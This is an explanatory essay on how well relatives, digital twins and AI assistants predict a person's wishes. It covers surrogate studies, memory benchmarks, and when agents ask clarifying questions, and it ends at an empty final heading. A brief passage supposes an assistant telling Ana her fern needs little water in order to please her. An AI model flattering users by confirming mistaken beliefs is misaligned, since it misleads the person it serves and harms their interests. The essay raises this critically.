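When a patient can't make decisions, doctors often ask a relative to make the choice the patient would have made. The relative can't ask the patient and usually can't observe anything that would help, so the estimate rests almost entirely on their shared past. David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of how accurate these estimates are in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). Patients said which treatments they would want in imagined medical situations, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The predictions were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would appoint.

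More surprisingly, the review found no gain from having discussed the patient's wishes beforehand, though some individual studies did. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (Clayton, Supiano and colleagues, 2024) lists two by Sulmasy and colleagues. In the larger, with 300 pairs, having talked about end-of-life care in detail multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by 1.89, which would raise a surrogate's accuracy from 60% to about 74%. But Moorman's research on 2,750 couples found that discussion made people less likely to say they didn't know, but no less likely to be wrong.

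The kind of conversation may explain part of the disagreement, because people can answer yes to "have you ever discussed this?" on the basis of a passing remark about not wanting to be a vegetable. A detailed talk is more likely to cover the choice researchers later ask about. But couples who have detailed talks probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so the figure of 1.89 may overstate the effect of talking. Moorman's result still suggests that a conversation can lead people to give a wrong answer when they would otherwise have said "I don't know."

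A more recent study, *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025), covered a wider range of wishes. It analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland, who rated how important various things would be to their partner in the last months of life. Depending on the question, between 35% and 81% gave exactly the answer their partner had given. They did worst on whether their partner cared about choosing where to die. On that question, 42% could not tell whether it was important or unimportant to their partner. More than 80% believed they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. The more confident respondents were somewhat more accurate. Those who felt they knew their partner's general wishes "very well" matched 0.66 more answers out of 11 than those who admitted knowing little, when the average was 5.1.

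The partners' best result was 81% correct, on whether the other person would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were unlikely to recover their mental capacity. About 95% of the people in the study said they would, so a stranger who always guessed yes would have been more accurate than the partners.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) tested this observation with a simple rule based on surveys of the American public. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, so a rule about people in general did as well as surrogates who knew the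 patient.

Relatives and the rule are equally accurate on average, but they may be wrong about different patients. The rule is wrong about every patient whose wishes differ from the majority's, and a relative's knowledge could matter most for those patients. If relatives and the rule do make different mistakes, doctors could do better by using both. Shalowitz and colleagues suggest this as one possibility, and replacing the relative as a more radical one.

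### Predicting oneself by mistake

Relatives may misjudge a person's wishes by predicting what they would want themselves. In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) asked 90 pairs of relatives at a Saudi hospital to rank 47 statements about dying, such as not wanting to die alone. Everyone ranked them once for themselves and once as they thought their relative would. The predictions correlated at 0.68 with the predictor's own ranking, but only at 0.42 with the relative's real one. After the researchers adjusted for the predictor's own views, the second correlation fell to 0.26.

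Projection can be accurate, since relatives often do want similar things. The remaining 0.26 suggests that people also knew something specific about their relative. But projection feels like knowledge, so people don't discount it when the other person is different from them. Spouses were the most confident predictors in this study, but siblings did best on several measures. Projection also can't fully explain the predictions, because about a third of them resembled neither person's real views.

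One of the Sulmasy results may be another sign of projection. Surrogates who had experienced life-sustaining treatment themselves were less accurate than those who had not; their odds of a correct prediction were 0.41 times as high. Perhaps they remembered how they had felt about it and assumed the patient would feel the same.

### Is this a fair test?

A defender of shared history could object that end-of-life choices are about the hardest test of it. A couple can be married for forty years without either of them having to decide about a ventilator, so their past contains very little evidence about that choice and they must extrapolate from how they have dealt with other things. Researchers also can't check the predictions against what an unconscious patient wants, so they compare them with what people said about an imagined coma while healthy, or at least conscious.

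This objection is strong, and it fits the other findings. Friends did well at inferring thoughts that drew on events they knew about. Dating partners beat random pairings on questions about each other's everyday likes and dislikes. Swann and Gill also point out that people mostly need to predict how a partner will behave when the two are together, which their study didn't measure and which may be much easier. Even in the medical research, surrogates did better than doctors in several studies.

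But an easier test wouldn't remove overconfidence. Swann and Gill's couples were overconfident about board games and cleaning, which they could have observed for themselves. And tests that use imagined medical choices may overstate relatives' accuracy in one respect, since relatives facing real choices have to make them while frightened, grieving and short of sleep.

### Ana changes her routine

Knowledge of a person can also go out of date. Suppose Ana moves her watering day from Sunday to Tuesday while the robot that knows her is away for repairs. The robot returns on a Tuesday and sees her take the jug. Starting from its old prior, it gives tea a probability of 0.83, as before, and is wrong. The robot with no history, judging from the jug alone, gives plants a probability of 0.73. This time it is right, though it is less confident than the robot that knows Ana.

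The returning robot could do better by trusting its memory less as the memory ages. Suppose Ana has a 2% chance each week of changing her watering day and, for simplicity, can only change it to Tuesday. The prior for plants on a Tuesday is 0.95 if she has changed the day and 0.05 if she hasn't. The robot averages the two, giving more weight to 0.95 the longer it has been away.

| Probability that Ana wants tea | Before she moves | After she takes the jug |
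|---|---|---|
| No history | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| History, assumes nothing has changed | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| History, allows for five weeks away | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| History, allows for six months away | 0.58 | 0.26 |

After five weeks there is a 10% chance that the routine has changed, which is enough to make the robot much less sure about tea. After six months its memory of Sundays is almost useless, and it can infer roughly what a stranger could. Other memories stay useful for longer. If Ana fills the kettle from the jug because of the shape of the tap, she will probably keep doing so for as long as she has that tap.

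Allowing for change also lets the robot learn from its mistake. If it comes back after five weeks and sees Ana water the plants, its probability that she has a new routine rises from 10% to 67%. When she takes the jug the next Tuesday, it will put the probability that she is going to water the plants at nearly 90%. A robot that is certain she still follows the old routine will treat the watering as one of her rare exceptions and keep expecting tea every Tuesday.

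Common ground can also go out of date, and then the speaker can be the one who is mistaken. The University of Konstanz's *Closeness-communication bias*, an account of research on how much children think their caregivers know, gives the example of someone who has just moved and assumes that a friend still knows her address. If she invites the friend to "my house", the friend may well go to the old one without asking, because the invitation sounds clear.

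## Models built from a person's records

A friend's knowledge of someone consists partly of facts, and a language model can now receive thousands of such facts as text. A digital twin is a language model given data on one real person and asked to answer as that person would. An assistant with long-term memory uses similar data to do things for the person. The records are not a shared history in either case, because the person may not know what is in them.

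The simplest way to supply records is to paste them into the prompt before the question. If they are too long, another model can summarise them, or a search program can pick out the past answers that most resemble the new question. Developers can also train a model further (fine-tune it) on many people's records and answers. Memory assistants usually save short notes from each conversation, such as "allergic to peanuts", and look up the relevant ones later.

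A model with no records of a person can guess how people tend to answer. That guess works like the prior in Bayes' theorem, and the records should shift it towards what this person would say. A test of a digital twin has to measure that shift, because a good guess about people in general will often be right without the records.

### What a two-hour interview adds

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, which covers Americans' attitudes and circumstances, filled in a personality questionnaire and played games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. On the General Social Survey, they gave the same answer both times 79.5% of the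 time, which is a sensible upper limit on how accurately a model could predict their answers.

An earlier version of the study divided the model's accuracy by the participants' consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) reports that twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on this measure and those built from demographics alone scored 0.74. In November 2026, Park and colleagues published new results using a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

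| What the model received | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |

The score of 0.92 makes the gain look larger than it is, because always giving the most common answer to each question would match 59.3% of answers and score 0.75. Demographics added only about one percentage point to that match rate. The interview closed half the gap between this baseline and people's consistency with their own answers, and the interview and survey answers together closed two-thirds of it.

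For 200 of the participants, Park and colleagues also compared the twins with a generic model that had no information about the person. Twins built from demographics matched the generic model on 75% of answers and the real person on 61%. Twins built from interviews and survey answers matched the generic model on 64% and the real person on 73%.

The same records did not help predict how people played the games, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share. The predictions had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, while predicting the group average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. People's own second attempts differed from their first by an average of 0.21. The researchers suggest that an interview may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when money is at stake.

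### How a typical answer can score well

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results. They used GPT-4.1 to build a twin of each participant from that person's answers to more than 500 questions, on subjects from personality to spending. They then ran 19 new studies with the same pool of people, covering 164 outcomes such as willingness to share a news article.

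| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All personal data | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, divided by the range of the scale. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. Because answers close to the person's get most of the credit, even random answers score 0.629. Twins built with hundreds of the person's answers were 0.002 more accurate than twins built with demographics alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

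Correlation across people measures, for one question at a time, whether the people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers. It can be the more revealing test. For example, Ana and four neighbours rate how much they like coffee, from 1 to 7. Ana's rating is 2 and everyone else's is 6. A model with no records guesses 6 for all of them. A model with records on all five people guesses one point too low each time.

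| | Ana | Each neighbour | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rating | 2 | 6 | | |
| Model without records | 6 | 6 | 0.87 | 0 |
| Model with records | 1 | 5 | 0.83 | 1 |

The model without records is more accurate on average, but it makes the same guess every time, so it would bring Ana coffee every morning. (Strictly, a correlation is undefined when every guess is the same, but Peng and colleagues count it as 0.) In research on couples, a stranger who always guessed "yes" would likewise have predicted one of people's wishes more accurately than their own partners did.

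Correlation has a weakness too, since it doesn't reflect an error that is the same for everybody, such as predicting every answer one point too high. A twin can therefore rank people correctly and still get each person's answer wrong. In one of Peng and colleagues' studies, on feeling a lack of control, full personal data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

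Across all 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the digital twins' answers and the people's was low, even with full data. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the outcomes. The records moved the twins' answers in roughly the right direction, but on average those answers were still closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the people the twins represented.

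### Why the two studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies score answers. Park and colleagues counted only matching answers, so a twin that missed by one point got no credit. Under Peng and colleagues' rule, the same miss on a seven-point scale would lose only a sixth of the credit. This partial credit makes any gain from personal data look smaller.

The correlations in the earlier version of Park and colleagues' study aren't comparable either, because each was calculated across one person's answers to different questions. Nearly everyone would rate a holiday above a visit to the dentist, so a model can get a high correlation this way without any information about the individual.

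But scoring can't explain why Peng and colleagues' twins were also so poor at telling people apart. I think how closely the records relate to the questions matters more.

The interviews covered work, family, beliefs and other subjects that are also in the General Social Survey. Park and colleagues removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interview questions, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten more. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, a model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work. Such an inference is legitimate, but it is easier than predicting how someone will react to something new.

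Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, interviewed American homeowners about windows and doors, then had interview-based twins predict how the same people would rate real commercials and mailings, which the interviews had not covered. Twins built from interviews with fixed questions had an accuracy of 0.742, compared with 0.726 for twins built from demographics. When an AI interviewer asked follow-up questions, people said about 50% more, but accuracy was almost the same, at 0.743. Showing the twin how the person had responded to one similar advertisement did improve its predictions of ratings.

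These gains are about as small as those Peng and colleagues found using the same measure of accuracy. The results of Park and colleagues' games are consistent with this, since the interviews contained little that was directly relevant to how people would split money. The choice of model may also matter, although Peng and colleagues tried several others, including Gemini 3 Pro, and never got an average correlation above 0.232.

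### Which records help

Two studies of long-running household surveys fit this explanation. Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German survey with more than 900 questions per person. The twins' best accuracy was 78.8%, and their best correlation across people was 0.590, three times Peng and colleagues' average. The held-out questions came from the same survey as the records, which probably explains much of the difference. More records helped, but less so once the model had the most informative three-quarters of the questions.

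*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used answers that people in a Dutch survey gave before 2023 to predict their later ones. On the survey's regular questions, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of answers when given no personal information, 50.7% when given background facts such as age and income, and 53.1% when also given a profile and the most relevant past answers. The personas were least accurate for people with unusual patterns of answers, for whom a typical guess is also least accurate.

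A few well-chosen facts can predict a person's choices better than a long file. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) tested whether a small model could predict if people would buy various products at a given price. With the full survey transcript, the model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Accuracy rose to 62.3% when the model instead received evidence from just seven questions, about restraint in spending and a taste for distinctive brands, plus a rule for when each should count. A repeat of the survey gave a similar gain. People's own answers to the two surveys agreed 85% of the time, so most of the possible improvement remained.

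Ordinary writing seems to be a weaker source. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026), Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person. The posts often added little to what the models could guess without them. GPT-4's average error on openness to experience was 0.50 points on a five-point scale, but about 1.1 for the least open quarter of people and 0.2 for the most open quarter. Its usual guess happened to be close to the scores of very open people.

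The models in that study were old or small, so the study is weak evidence about what current models could infer from the same posts. Its method is still useful because splitting the results by people's scores reveals failures with unusual people that an average error can hide.

### Recalling a preference and acting on it

An assistant needs to use the right fact about a person at the right moment, not predict how they would fill in a questionnaire. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) tested separately whether an assistant knew a user's preferences and whether it acted on them, using 1,000 preferences belonging to 50 simulated people. For example, they asked the assistant directly whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In another test, they asked it to plan a spring picnic and checked whether the plan took the user's pollen allergy into account.

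Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled preferences 99.3% of the time when users had stated them outright, but only 49.0% of the time when they had come up in passing, as in an email the user wanted polished. None of the 16 systems acted on more than about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The systems were weakest on health and therapy, where a mistake could do the most harm.

The test for acting on a preference may be slightly too strict. An answer passed only if it reflected the preference better than the same model's answer without any memory, so a model whose ordinary picnic plan already avoided pollen could fail. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. When a separate program stored the memories, the share of recalled preferences that GPT-4o-mini acted on rose from 16.3% to 54.6%, which suggests that how a fact is presented to a model affects whether the model uses it.

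*VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents longer tasks, such as ordering deliveries and booking travel, for 56 simulated users whose preferences changed over time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.503 when it could see a user's whole history and 0.454 when it had to rely on its own notes. It succeeded on all four attempts at only about a third of the tasks.

Even when the researchers gave the agents each user's true preferences, the best family of models averaged only 0.527. The agents often chose popular or highly rated items over ones that suited the user, much as a poor digital twin gives the typical answer. They also did badly on tasks that required them to notice a missing fact and ask for it or look it up. Claude models averaged 0.274 on these tasks and 0.460 on the others.

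### Memories that are out of date

Memory assistants also make the mistake of using outdated information, as the robot did when it came back to Ana's kitchen after she had changed her watering day. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) introduced Memora, a benchmark in which ten simulated users talk to an assistant over a week, a month or a quarter, and change or delete some of what they have told it. A response gains points for using current information and loses points for using outdated information. The table gives the best score by any system, out of 100.

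| Task | After a week | After a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering facts | 71.8 | 40.8 |
| Recommending something | 68.9 | 53.4 |
| Reasoning over several facts | 30.0 | 11.0 |

The researchers examined 25 bad recommendations and traced 16 of them to outdated memories. In one case, the assistant suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction. Programs built to store memories lost more points for outdated information as the history grew. Models that read the conversations directly lost fewer, but only because the older conversations no longer fit in the prompt.

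Developers have since replaced most of the models tested on these three benchmarks, so current assistants may well score higher. But the users in all three are simulated, and Memora's users mention every change of mind at some point in a conversation. Real people often stop doing something without saying so.

### The pull towards agreement

Records of someone's opinions also make it easier for a model to tell them what they want to hear. Suppose an assistant has noted that Ana thinks ferns need very little water, and she asks why hers is turning brown. Ana would blame the radiator, so a digital twin that did the same would represent her accurately. An assistant that gave that answer would please her by confirming her opinion, but the fern she is trying to keep alive would dry out.

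Memory benchmarks can't show how often assistants treat a user's mistaken beliefs as facts, because they mostly reward responses that fit what the user has said. Such responses are appropriate when the user has mentioned a peanut allergy, but not when the user is mistaken. An assistant could reduce the risk by storing "Ana believes ferns need little water" separately from facts about ferns and from what Ana wants for her ferns. Peng and colleagues noticed a related tendency in digital twins, which were more likely than people to give socially desirable answers.

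### Privacy and consent

Participants in Park and colleagues' study agreed to academic use of their data. Other researchers can apply to see the survey answers, but the team has not released the interviews or the twins built from them, and it rules out commercial use. The ban on commercial use is more important now that three of the researchers have co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behaviour.

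Limits like these are hard to enforce once data has spread. The Facebook posts that Di Cursi and colleagues used came from an app whose users had volunteered them for research. Distribution of the dataset ended around 2018 because of privacy concerns, but 10,000 posts by 250 people are still on public websites, where anyone can build twins from them.

Kinzinger and Hartmann propose that companies build twins from data they already hold, such as customer databases and loyalty programmes. This would be cheap, but someone who joined a loyalty programme for the discounts has not agreed to let a shop question a model of them. Meaningful consent would have to specify what the twin is for and who may question it, and cover inferences about things the person never said. Memory assistants may also store other people's secrets. If Ana asks for help with an email about her sister's illness, the assistant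 may save a fact that her sister never agreed to share.

People also need to be able to withdraw consent, which requires deleting any summaries and notes as well as the original record. Deletion is harder after fine-tuning, because the records have shaped the model itself. In Memora, systems sometimes reused information that users had asked them to forget, which suggests that even explicit deletion is unreliable.

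Keeping fewer records in the first place would help. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Researchers who want to predict survey answers could therefore discard most of what people told them with little loss of accuracy. The choice is harder for an assistant, because it can't tell in advance which detail will matter. Deleting a random 80% of its notes might remove the record of a person's peanut allergy.

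## Asking the person directly

An assistant with no record of a peanut allergy can still ask about one. Asking questions, or elicitation, doesn't depend on what the person has already done or said. But every question takes their time, so an agent needs a way to tell whether the answer would be worth the interruption.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists worked out such a method in the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models:

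value of a question = expected payoff after the answer − expected payoff without it − cost of asking

The payoff measures how well the agent's action suits the person. To find the first term, the agent works out the best payoff it could expect after each possible answer, then averages these payoffs, weighted by how likely each answer is. It then asks the question with the highest value, or acts at once if no question's value is above zero.

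Suppose the right help is worth 10 points to Ana and the wrong help −10, and her answers are right 95% of the time, as before. The robot without the history has seen her take the jug and gives plants a probability of 0.73. If it acts on that, it can expect 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 10, or about 4.5 points. If it asks and does as she says, it can expect 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10, or 9 points, so asking gains it about 4.5. The robot with the Sunday history can already expect 6.5 points from making tea, so asking would gain it only 2.5. If interrupting Ana takes away 3 points, the first robot should ask and the second should make tea without asking.

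| Gain from asking, before the cost | Robot without the history | Robot with the history |
|---|---|---|
| Before Ana moves | 7.0 | 0 |
| After she takes the jug | 4.5 | 2.5 |

Before Ana moves, the second robot gains exactly 0 from asking, because neither answer would give it a reason to change its plan. It is already 95% sure of tea, and hearing "plants" would only bring it to 50–50. Once Ana takes the jug, this robot becomes less sure, so asking starts to be useful. Asking becomes less useful for the other robot, because seeing her take the jug removes some of its doubt.

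Shared history therefore makes some questions not worth asking, but only if the history is accurate. If Ana has moved her watering day to Tuesday and the robot doesn't know, it will still value the question at 2.5 points. Asking would actually gain it nearly 19, because otherwise it would almost certainly give the wrong help. An overconfident agent underestimates the value of the questions it most needs to ask.

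The stakes matter too. If Ana loses 1 point for unwanted hot water instead of 10, the gain for the robot with the history falls from 2.5 to about 1. Dong and colleagues tested whether language models could take stakes into account in games of twenty questions, where the model had to identify either an animal, worth 1 point, or a patient's illness, worth 10. With the same penalty per question, the model kept asking for longer about the illness. When the penalty was 0.05, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with this method. The best alternative, which always asked a fixed number of questions, scored 3.65 even after the researchers chose the best number.

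The method did worse when the penalty for asking questions was high. With a penalty of 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, although asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate probabilities shouldn't, on average, do worse by asking questions than by asking none. The models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals, which may be why the method overestimated the value of its questions.

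### Imagining someone's view and asking for it

People who want to avoid asking often try to imagine themselves in the other person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, found that 68% of 336 people surveyed online expected this to make predictions about others more accurate. The researchers then ran 25 experiments, telling some participants to take the other person's perspective. The tasks included reading emotions from faces, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting what a spouse would like to do.

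Over all 25 experiments, the instruction lowered accuracy by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants tried harder to see the other person's view and tended to rely less on their own, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. In an earlier study by Hoch, spouses would have predicted each other's answers better if they had given their own. The comparison groups in the 25 experiments were also predicting what someone else thought, so the experiments tested the effect of extra effort to imagine a person's view. They don't suggest that people could do without considering it.

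The last experiment, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average, also tested asking. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how far the other would agree with 20 opinion statements. Some predictors used whatever method they liked. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if living it themselves. The rest spent the five minutes asking their partner about all of the statements, or only the even- or odd-numbered ones. Partners replied in their own words, so the predictors still had to turn a remark like "I suppose so" into a number.

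| Preparation | Correlation with partner's opinions | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right | Confidence, 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 | 7.3 |
| Imagining partner's day | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 7.1 |
| Asking, even-numbered | 0.65 | 7.4 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| Asking, odd-numbered | 0.66 | 6.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Asking, all | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 | 7.6 |

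The fall from 0.50 to 0.39 could be chance, but the people who had imagined their partner's day were clearly less accurate on another measure, the average distance between prediction and answer. Asking improved accuracy on every measure.

Some predictors had just heard their partner's opinion on every statement, but this hardly affected how confident they felt. The differences in rated confidence were small enough to be chance. On average, people thought they had got about 14 of the 20 exactly right, when they had got 6. Someone who feels as sure before asking as they would afterwards sees little reason to ask.

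The test favored asking. The partners had given their opinions only minutes earlier, and may have stuck to them because they had said them aloud. This makes it more surprising that people who had asked about everything still got fewer than half of the answers exactly right.

### How far one answer reaches

People who asked about half of the statements did as well on that half as people who asked about all the statements. On the other half, they did no better than people who hadn't asked anything. Their overall correlation of about 0.65 covers both the opinions they had just heard and the ones they were still guessing.

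Eyal and colleagues had expected this, because they designed the questionnaire's statements to be unrelated to one another. With related statements, an answer to one would have been a clue to others. The experiment therefore shows how little an answer can reveal beyond the question asked, but it doesn't show how much answers usually reveal. That depends on how closely a person's wishes are related, and on whether the agent knows which ones are. If Ana says she wants tea, the robot can infer that she would like the kettle on and a clean cup, but not how much water her fern needs.

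A user's answer to one question can leave out other background conditions of their request. A user who explains which project some old documents belong to may still not have said whether the documents have a backup. An agent can't ask about every such condition, so it does better to ask questions whose answers also help it infer other conditions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that rates a question about one preference by how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty about the user's other preferences.

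### How often AI agents ask

People's requests to AI agents often don't match what they want. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, analysed 16,596 conversations from ten weeks on a commercial agent platform. In 23.7% of the sessions on which two judges agreed, the request differed from the user's intent, for example because the user had left out a detail or assumed something false. These sessions took more steps and received lower ratings. The analysis covered only sessions with several turns, which may well contain more misunderstandings than sessions that end after one reply.

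Older language models rarely responded to such gaps with a question. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson et al., 2025) tested 25 models on 500 simulated requests that each lacked crucial information. The average score for asking clarifying questions was 24.2%, and 12 of the older models scored under 10%. The four newest models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2% and 81.4%. The scores reflect the quality of the questions as well as their frequency, so a response lost four points out of ten, for instance, if its questions missed the most important gap. Sturgeon and colleagues also point out that an experienced user who knows a request is vague may prefer a good guess to a delay.

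In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) measured how often ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked for clarification when a factual question had several possible readings. One example is who played Annie, since there are three films of that name with different actresses. Even the models that asked most did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet when asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes for 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Those figures overstate how well the models recognized ambiguity, because many also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous.

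More recent agents do ask, and ask more when a task is harder. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, a programming agent, and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is sensible if complex tasks leave more undecided. Anthropic cautions that the agent may still ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

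Models still differ widely. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or scheduling staff, and withheld facts that only a simulated member of staff knew. They told the models to ask questions before planning, because the first plan would count. GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 8.2 questions per task and GLM-5.3 Flash asked 0.6. GPT-6.1 Sol's first plan was unworkable in 58% of tasks, and GLM-5.3 Flash's in 98%. When the models had all the facts at the start, between 5% and 28% of plans were unworkable, depending on the model, so most of the failures came from facts the models hadn't found out.

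### When asking helps and when it hurts

Zhang, Chao and colleagues also built a benchmark, Drift-Bench++, that compares how agents do when they can and can't ask the user questions. Its simulated users make requests that leave out or misstate part of what they want, and may change their minds without saying so. The table gives the success rates of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, when it couldn't ask anything and when it could ask in a straightforward way.

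| Setting | No questions | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 54.8% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 67.6% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 55.3% |

The airline results varied by about four points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. Asking helped least in shopping, where the agent often succeeded without finding out everything the user wanted. The researchers suggest that asking helps more in customer service because misunderstandings there have more serious consequences.

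In theory, a free question can't lower an agent's expected payoff if the agent knows how far to trust the person, since it can always ignore the answer. But asking can lower the expected payoff of an agent that trusts the person too much. Suppose Ana's answers were right only 60% of the time, but the robot with the history treated them as 95% reliable and did whatever she said. Asking would then reduce its expected payoff from 6.5 points to 2.

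Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) found in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* that asking can make language models less accurate. In their problems, a person has told a robot only some of their goals and has made a plan based on false beliefs about the starting situation. The models saw the plan and the goals the robot had been told, and had to list all of the person's goals. None of the models asked a question without being told to. The researchers then had them ask questions and try again.

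With the person's answers, Gemma-4-26B got the whole list of goals right in 42% of block-stacking problems, up from 13%. But Qwen3.5-27B fell from 52% to 37% on problems about rovers that collect and send images. It found nearly as many of the hidden goals as before (70%, compared with 75%), but the share of its lists that included goals the person didn't have rose from 5% to 34%.

A language model also played the human in this study, which may explain some of the harm. It had the correct goals and sometimes listed them all. At other times it included false statements in its replies, such as that the goals in the robot's file were complete. Qwen may also have misread good answers, since Sikes and Sreedharan didn't measure how often a misleading reply caused a wrong list. The experiment is better evidence that models can misuse answers than of how much real people's answers would help.

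Real people reply differently from simulated ones. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the member of staff in 79 sessions. When the agent proposed an unworkable plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, often saying only that the plan was wrong, compared with 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies. But the same agent's first plan was unworkable more often with the simulated user (48.5% of tasks) than with people (32.9%). People may also be unsure of their own aims or be led by the wording of a question, as the next section discusses.

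### Choosing the question

An agent that has decided to ask still has to pick a question. A common method is to choose the one with the highest expected information gain, meaning the one whose answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty the most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

uncertainty = −sum of P(goal) × log₂ P(goal) over all the goals

The expected information gain of a question is the uncertainty before asking it minus the average uncertainty after the answer. The unit is the bit, which is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss.

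If Ana is equally likely to want any of eight teas, the robot's uncertainty is 3 bits. Assuming she answers correctly, "Is it the Darjeeling?" has an expected gain of only 0.54 bits, since the answer will probably be no. Asking if it's one of four named teas has an expected gain of 1 bit. The robot can always find the right tea with three questions that each halve the remaining options, while asking about the teas one at a time takes more than four questions on average.

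*BED-LLM* (2025) uses expected information gain to choose a language model's questions, both in twenty questions and when predicting a user's preferences. Zhang, Chao and colleagues tried this method in their shopping tasks. Users revealed 48.5% of their hidden requirements, compared with 33.9% under straightforward asking, but the agent's success rate rose only from 54.8% to 56.0%.

One reason to expect this is that information gain ignores whether the uncertainty matters. Suppose the robot without the history also doesn't know which of two radio stations Ana would like on, and the wrong one would be 1 point worse for her. If answers are right 95% of the time, asking about the radio has an expected gain of 0.71 bits, and asking whether she wants tea or is watering the plants has an expected gain of 0.59. A robot that goes by information gain will therefore ask about the radio, even though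 that answer is worth 0.45 points and the answer about the tea or plants is worth 4.5.

Tang and colleagues used optimisation software to work out which facts mattered in their planning tasks. In one task, a confectioner must choose the most profitable blend of ingredients. The day's prices for glucose syrup and maltose both reduce the profit, but only the maltose price changes the best blend. An agent that asked about the syrup price would learn why profits were down but would have no reason to change the blend.

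The researchers also paired facts that changed the best plan with similar facts that didn't. For instance, one vehicle's deadline affected the best route while another's did not. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the similar facts that didn't, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. In the larger tasks this advantage disappeared, and GPT-6.1 Sol learned only 37% of the facts that mattered despite asking about 11 questions per task.

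These tasks were harsh in that the simulated staff answered only questions about specific items. An agent couldn't learn anything by asking "Is there anything else I should know?", which might be the best question to ask a real dispatcher.

Models can learn to choose better questions. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains them to imitate a program that always asks the question with the highest expected information gain. But the training didn't carry over to kinds of task it hadn't included, and users of an assistant for the general public may bring kinds of task it wasn't trained on.

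### When patience runs out

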